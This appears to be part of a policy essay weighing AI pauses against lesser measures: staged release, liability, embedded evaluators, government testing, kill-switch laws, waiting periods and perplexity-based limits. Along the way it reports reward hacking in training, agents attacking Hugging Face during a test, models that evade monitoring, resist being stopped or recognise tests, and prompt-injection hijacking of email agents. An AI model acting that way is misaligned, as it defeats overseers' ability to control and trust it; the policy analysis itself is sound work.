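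The halts with the most specific conditions, Italy's on ChatGPT and the grounding of the 737 MAX, also ended soonest after those conditions were set. OpenAI had a list to work through, and Boeing had a known fault to correct. Nobody specified what would count as proof that internet votes were safe. But OpenAI and Boeing had easier problems, and clear conditions are easier to write for easy problems. A clear condition can also end a halt without making anything much safer, as the new policy on gain-of-function research did. The better conditions addressed the weakness itself, for instance with a second sensor or bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

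Each halt also left people with an alternative. Soldiers could vote by post or fax, airlines could fly other planes, and biologists could run other experiments. This limited the losses, although airlines and Boeing still lost billions of dollars. A company told to stop its email agent from sending messages can also have its staff send them. A worldwide halt on frontier training, however, would leave developers with no substitute for larger models.

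### How far the comparison goes

Five cases are so few that, even if they were a random sample, finding none that rested on proven unfixability would be compatible with up to 45 per cent of all such halts resting on it (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, since all five are well-known halts that somebody ordered or agreed to. A fair test of when a halt is justified would include the many times people called for one and nobody acted, whether or not disaster followed.

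These halts required persuading far fewer people than an AI pause would. One department ran SERVE, one company made the 737 MAX and one company ran ChatGPT. The US government paid for much of the virus research it wanted to stop, and the biologists who agreed to the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA belonged to a small community that had no products to sell yet. By contrast, thousands of businesses build AI agents. Frontier developers are few, but they compete for enormous profits and some are in rival countries, so the 1974 moratorium is weak evidence that they would stop voluntarily.

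None of the five halts had to overcome resistance from the technology itself. A grounded aircraft, for example, also stays on the ground. Perez argues that AI agents are new in this respect, because a sufficiently capable one could act strategically to avoid being stopped. The success of the five halts is therefore weak evidence about whether a halt would hold if it were ordered after a dangerous AI was already running.

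## Responses short of a pause

If a dangerous AI might resist being switched off, governments have a reason to act before anyone builds it. Without pausing the whole category, they can keep AI out of certain jobs, limit who uses it, inspect the companies that make it, or slow the most dangerous part of the work. The table lists these measures from narrowest to broadest.

| Measure | Part of the danger it addresses | Who can enforce it |
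|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents out of sensitive uses | Strangers hijacking agents that have valuable powers | The organisation using the agent, or its regulator |
| Release to vetted users only | Misuse by customers | The developer |
| Incident reporting, liability and insurance | Careless development and use | Regulators, courts and insurers |
| Evaluators inside companies | Problems in training and internal use that outsiders can't see | The developer, unless a law requires access |
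| Testing with power to block | Models that fail a safety test | Government |
| Waiting periods and capability limits | Capabilities that grow faster than safeguards | Developers by agreement, or government by law |

### Keeping agents out of sensitive uses

An organisation can follow AI Now's advice to keep agents out of critical infrastructure without waiting for a new law or for its competitors to do the same. If an electricity company never connects an agent to its control systems, nobody can reach those systems by hijacking the agent, even if prompt injection is unfixable. The company can reverse the decision when a better-contained agent becomes available.

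US regulators have already restricted another kind of AI in this way. Perez describes a 2024 court order that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any models derived from them. The order removed the technology from one sensitive setting without restricting other users.

However, the order came after Rite Aid had already used the system on its customers, and confirmation of the deletion depended on the company's sworn statement. An outsider can't easily confirm that nobody kept a copy of a model. A ban on use is easier to check in a shop full of cameras than in a back office where an AI agent reads email, so a rule about agents would probably need inspections or reports from staff.

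### Release to vetted users only

The clearest example of staged access is Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, which has heavier safeguards, to the public. OpenAI objected to staggering the release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 but did so at the government's request.

Staged access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool. The more people who can use the tool, the sooner an attacker is likely to gain access. Suppose 50 organisations each give 200 employees access, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an attacker in during the year. The chance that at least one employee lets an attacker in is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). With 10 organisations, it is about 18 per cent. The developer can close a misused account, which makes this kind of leak less serious than the theft of the model itself.

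Vetting customers doesn't make a model any harder to hijack, since a trusted hospital's agent still reads email from strangers. It also doesn't prevent harm that starts inside the laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Incident reporting, liability and insurance

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Perez points out that neither law lets anyone interrupt the model during or after such an incident.

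Developers that report problems in training can help others avoid them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in February it had undone part of the training of Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks. In April it had frozen some of its training environments. It announced neither decision at the time. Prompt reports would have given its rivals several more months to look for similar problems.

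Some people would rely mainly on the courts. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, published in October 2025, proposes to leave AI development unregulated, make the largest developers disclose their safety practices, and let people harmed by AI sue under existing law. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and thinks obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company that failed to take reasonable care.

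Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $10 billion. It could therefore decide against spending $11 billion to remove the risk, even though the expected damage is far greater. Lawsuits work better when an email agent is hijacked, because the victims are alive, can count their losses and may be able to show who was careless.

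Insurers could encourage care by charging more to cover agents that can make payments unsupervised. But they would struggle with correlated failures. If 10,000 insured businesses relied on one model, an insurer might go years without a claim and then receive 10,000 in a week. An insurer facing that risk might exclude AI from its policies, and the businesses would lose both their cover and the financial incentive to be careful.

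### Evaluators inside the company

Courts and insurers mostly learn about a danger after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

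An evaluator with this access could notice that a company had ignored a warning during training, which no test of the released product would reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this access, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. But thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided it in full, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

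The arrangement is too new for anyone to know how much harm it prevents. It also leaves the final decision with the company. An evaluator can report a serious problem, but managers can carry on unless a law requires them to act on it.

### Government testing with power to block

The US executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. It expressly did not authorise compulsory licences or compulsory approval before release. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under a voluntary agreement.

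A power to block would cover a developer that refused to cooperate. Anthropic accepted such a power in principle, even while objecting to the suspension of Fable 5, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The suspension shows why those conditions matter. Officials barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. Because officials never published the evidence behind the order, outsiders had little way to check whether it had made anyone safer.

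The power is only as useful as the tests it relies on. A testing agency can find out whether an email agent obeys planted instructions much more easily than it can find out whether a frontier model would behave well in a situation that testers can't safely create. thezvi also doubts that compulsory risk reports would be hard to game, noting that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy of its own.

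### What it takes to stop a running system

Blocking a release is much simpler than stopping an AI that thousands of businesses already use. Perez examines how people have stopped harmful systems and what the law allows them to do.

He started with 1,480 cases, dating from 2003 to 2026, in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of them to develop his method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then classified the other 1,400 separately, without seeing each other's answers. For each incident they had to decide:

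- whether AI was central to the harm;
- what, if anything, stopped the system;
- whether a stop was possible, and if none was available, whether technology or legal authority was missing.

Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. He resolved disagreements by rules he had set beforehand, and he himself decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of the retained incidents. Since most incidents had no stop, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

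*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

*κ* was 0.46 here, which implies chance agreement of about 63 per cent. The models agreed only 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop was possible, with a *κ* of 0.32. Perez's count of stops is therefore more reliable than his explanation of why there were so few.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80 per cent. In the other 241:

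| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from officials | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't mean that four out of five harmful systems stayed in use. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, the crash was over before anyone could intervene, so Perez counts it as having no stop.

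In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, there was no way to stop it. Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. He classified incidents involving deepfakes and similar material as legal gaps because, in his view, the main thing missing was a duty to remove the material. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is unreliable detection software would count many of these incidents as technical gaps.

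The pattern was different for systems that pursued a goal over many steps with little supervision. In 30 of the 35 such incidents where no stop was available, the technology to stop the system was missing. This supports the worry that agents are hard to stop, but 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so it is weak evidence about assistants that read email. Only two of all 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, though Perez's records end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

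Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards, company policies and other instruments. The seven with binding requirements come from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Most of them cover a service, its use or its sale, and only three address a system while it is running:

- the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to press it;
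- a South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, although Perez doubts that such a scattered power would work in an emergency;
- Vietnam's law lets officials require a temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident.

The frontier safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover decisions to develop or release a model, but none of them explains how to stop a model that customers are already using.

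An agent may also have to be stopped in several places. Suppose the email assistant starts forwarding private messages to a stranger. The developer can stop the model from producing new commands, but the software may still carry out those it has already received. The business can disconnect the mailbox, but the agent may find another way to send the messages. Nobody can retrieve the ones it has sent. Perez lists six places to intervene, from the model to the power supply, and no law in force covers the servers that run the agent, their processors or their electricity.

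The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would fill part of this gap. It would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, suspend a particular kind of use, and shut the system down. After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps. They would also have to preserve the model and its records for investigators.

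Requiring businesses to be able to stop a system is far less disruptive than making them stop it, so under the threshold rule for pauses, the requirement is justified at a much lower probability of danger. A business also needs another way to do the system's work. For example, a hospital that can't schedule operations without its AI agent will hesitate to switch it off, regardless of what the law allows.

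### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay would give the US government power over a model much earlier, from the start of training. He proposes a law for frontier developers only, built on five principles that Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

1. Developers assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
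2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

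The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better successor without human involvement and that successor does the same. Developers would wait before letting a new model influence the next one, which would give researchers time to study it. The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. Developers could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

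Anthropic is trying out a much shorter wait of 14 days, which starts when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It can use the model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe for internal use.

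A waiting period has little effect while development is slow, but would have much more if development became very fast. Suppose each new model takes 120 days to build once the previous one is available for research, and nothing useful happens during the wait. A 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations from about 3.0 to 2.7 a year, and a 90-day wait to 1.7. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

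If AI could build its successor in a day, the length of the wait would almost entirely determine how many generations could be built in a year. A 14-day wait would allow about 24, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's trial can show whether a wait is workable, but 14 days would only weakly limit the rapid self-improvement that Amodei fears.

Even the longer wait would need careful definitions. A developer could divide one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable". It could also label ordinary research as safety work, since making a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. Embedded evaluators might notice either tactic if they had enough access.

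The fifth principle comes closest to a pause. Amodei prefers it to a limit on computing power, but he leaves the thresholds to an agency. If safety fell behind, the agency could stop a developer from training a model until safety caught up. He rejects a halt on all AI development, yet this power would let a government halt every frontier developer in turn if none could meet the standard.

### Pachocki's limits and what perplexity measures

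A capability threshold requires a way to measure capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other measurements. Developers would agree on a limit and not pass it until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before answering for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors stop being useful if the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing.

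OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, its log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*)/*n*

The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to correct tokens is e^(−*L*). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures convert as follows.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
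|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These differences look small, but Pachocki argues that major new abilities appeared along the way, and he doesn't know what the next ones will be. He also thinks AI could produce a flood of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, too fast for monitoring to keep up. A measure of the model itself would still work if AI did most of the research, but a limit on computing power would miss improvements in methods.

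However, perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. Scores depend on the test text, which for OpenAI is its own internal code, and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 800 tokens with a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both predict the whole file equally well, since the total is 800 for each, but the first appears much better.

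Dividing the total by the size of the file in bytes would remove this difference. A direct comparison is also possible. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokens, and the model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But few companies will have access to a competitor's private test.

Perplexity doesn't measure gains from later training, so it can greatly understate progress. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its effort into later training. That is a good reason to insist on the "other measurements", which Pachocki leaves undefined.

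Finally, some text is inherently unpredictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose this floor is 0.60. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.97 covers about 5 per cent of the remaining distance, while one from 0.70 to 0.68 covers 20 per cent. The same change in score could mean a much larger gain in ability near the floor, where a mistake in setting the limit would matter most.

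Pachocki named no initial limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity is useful for detecting acceleration within one company, but it isn't yet reliable enough to be the only basis for requiring a company to stop.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

Eight days later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a broader reason for such limits. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence surpasses people, which could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

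This argument goes further than the usual one about misaligned AI. If it is right, making a model share human values wouldn't be enough to justify building it. Society would also have to decide how much more capable than people the model should be, and developers couldn't settle that with a safety test.

OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal gives governments no specific role and doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Amodei's plan would let a public agency stop a developer that disagreed, whereas under OpenAI's the other companies could apparently do little except complain or abandon the limit themselves.

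### Developers' voluntary halts

Developers have already paused some work without a law requiring it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal activities involving the model if they didn't meet stricter security rules, and moved the model to isolated test environments, while development continued. It released Astra less than four weeks after the announcement. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a pause that Altman and Brockman say had a "real competitive cost".

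Anthropic's delay is narrower but started earlier in the process. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and says it has found and corrected over 18,000 internal security problems.

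These sacrifices weaken the claim that no leading company would ever stop first, but they are small compared with the time Amodei hopes to gain. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. It would take nearly nine six-week delays to gain one year. Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing frontier models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

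Voluntary promises are also easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Perez finds that by July Anthropic promised in its policy to delay development "as needed" in two of three scenarios about competitors. The promise was therefore weakest in a close race, when pausing would most set the company back.

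Anthropic delayed its next model even after dropping the pledge, so dropping it didn't rule out stopping. But the decision now depends more on its managers' judgement, and the company has had public shareholders since November. thezvi quotes the company's stock market filing, which says that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Altman and Brockman face a similar problem, since they don't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A law that bound every frontier developer would help with both problems.

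### Too weak, self-serving or illegal?

Supporters of a ban think these proposals leave developers too free. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Casar's reply to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". This objection is strong against voluntary limits but weaker against Amodei's second and fifth principles, under which an agency could block such a model if it could recognise one and was willing to act.

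Others suspect the companies' motives. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors. It notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers that now look modest. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic was sincere when it called in June for a way to slow AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market debut.

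The companies do stand to gain, and limiting the law to frontier developers only partly answers the complaint, because a newcomer would face the same costs as soon as it caught up. But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Anthropic also lost time against its rivals by delaying training, which is hard to explain as pure marketing. Support for rules that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

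Coordination could also be illegal. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a court might treat a joint promise not to build better models as such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company can delay its own training without this risk, but Pachocki's common limit requires rivals to agree. Congress could remove the antitrust risk by imposing the limit itself or by exempting a narrow safety agreement. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, though Democratic victories in November's midterm elections made legislation more likely.

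Others support security standards because they would help people adopt AI sooner. Suppose a hospital would gain $400,000 from an email agent, but half the agents on the market would cost it $1 million in stolen records and the other half nothing. If the hospital can't tell them apart, the expected loss from theft is $500,000, which is more than the gain, so it shouldn't buy one. A reliable standard would let it buy a safe one. Where agents can be hijacked, stricter rules can therefore lead to wider use.

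The argument is less reassuring for frontier models. A standard that made customers trust current products would bring developers more money to train future ones, whose dangers the standard might not cover. Security standards therefore support adoption of the systems they test, but they can't replace a limit on more capable systems.

### When lesser measures run out

A lesser measure is not enough if the harm can happen before it takes effect, after it expires, or where it can't be enforced. Vetting customers does not protect against a model that escapes during training. Liability does not help after a catastrophe that leaves no one to bring a claim or answer it. A waiting period fails if the dangerous behaviour appears only after it ends, and a power to shut a system down fails once copies are running where no authority can reach them.

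Most hijackable agents are still far from justifying a pause. Testers can attack them safely, businesses can take away their permissions, and users can usually go back to doing the work themselves. These measures would no longer be enough if businesses kept giving unrestricted agents access to payments and passwords despite the rules, and regulators couldn't inspect enough of those businesses. A regulator would then have reason to suspend that kind of agent until developers built in limits on that access.

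With frontier models, the measures are more likely to fail because nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as log-perplexity approaches 0.7, and he expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. Embedded evaluators would then see good behaviour without knowing whether the model would behave the same way outside a test, and an agency with the power to block a model would have no reliable test to base its decision on.

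Pachocki's proposal implies that if developers reach the limit first, they have to stop there until researchers reach the monitoring milestone. That would be a pause on every more capable model. If the companies never agreed on a limit, or one of them went past it, only a government could impose that pause.
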